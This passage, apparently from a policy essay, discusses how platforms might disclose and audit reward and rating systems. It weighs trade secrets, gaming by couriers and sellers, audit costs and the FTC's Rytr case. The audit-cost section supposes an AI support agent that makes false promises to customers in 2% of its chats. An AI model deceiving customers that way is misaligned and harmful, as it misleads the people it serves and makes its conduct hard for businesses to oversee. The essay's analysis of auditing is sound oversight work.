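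Companies object that this would give away trade secrets. The objection is weaker for the general form of a reward than for its details, since DoorDash, DiDi and Meituan have chosen to publish descriptions of theirs. They tended to withhold the exact weights, which are often what couriers most need to know. A reasonable compromise is to publish the form and show the weights to a regulator or an independent expert bound by confidentiality. The Platform Work Directive similarly lets workers' representatives bring in an expert to examine major changes, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert.

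Disclosure might also make gaming easier. Sellers who know the threshold for a badge can aim for it, as American car-repair shops seem to do with Yelp's half stars. A 2019 EU regulation requires platforms to explain the main factors in their search rankings but, because of this risk, lets them withhold details that would help people manipulate the results.

How serious the risk is depends on the measure. If couriers learn that the platform counts missing items, the easiest response is to check the bag, which is what the platform wants, but if it counts stars, they can ask customers for high ratings. In an audit, the company can know what an inspector will check without knowing which orders are tests.

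Cost is less of an obstacle for a large platform than it may sound. If an auditor needs ten minutes to compare one support chat with the payment records, 400 chats take about 67 hours. With an agent that makes false promises in 2% of its chats, the auditor should find about eight. The chance of finding none is

0.98⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%

compared with 13% for a manager who reads 100.

A small restaurant chain that buys its support agent from a supplier may not be able to spare 67 hours, but the CMA would still hold it responsible for what the agent told customers. It would make more sense for the supplier to pay for one audit and share the results with every business that uses the agent. A chain that changed the agent's instructions or refund powers would still need to repeat some of the tests.

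Concerns about burdening AI companies have already affected enforcement in the United States. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce false reviews, from offering any AI service that generates reviews. According to Mondaq, the agency later set the order aside because it decided that the original complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. An American proposal to inspect companies' training rewards would probably face the same objection, and it would be harder to defend than the Rytr order because most companies that train on ratings don't want to deceive anyone.
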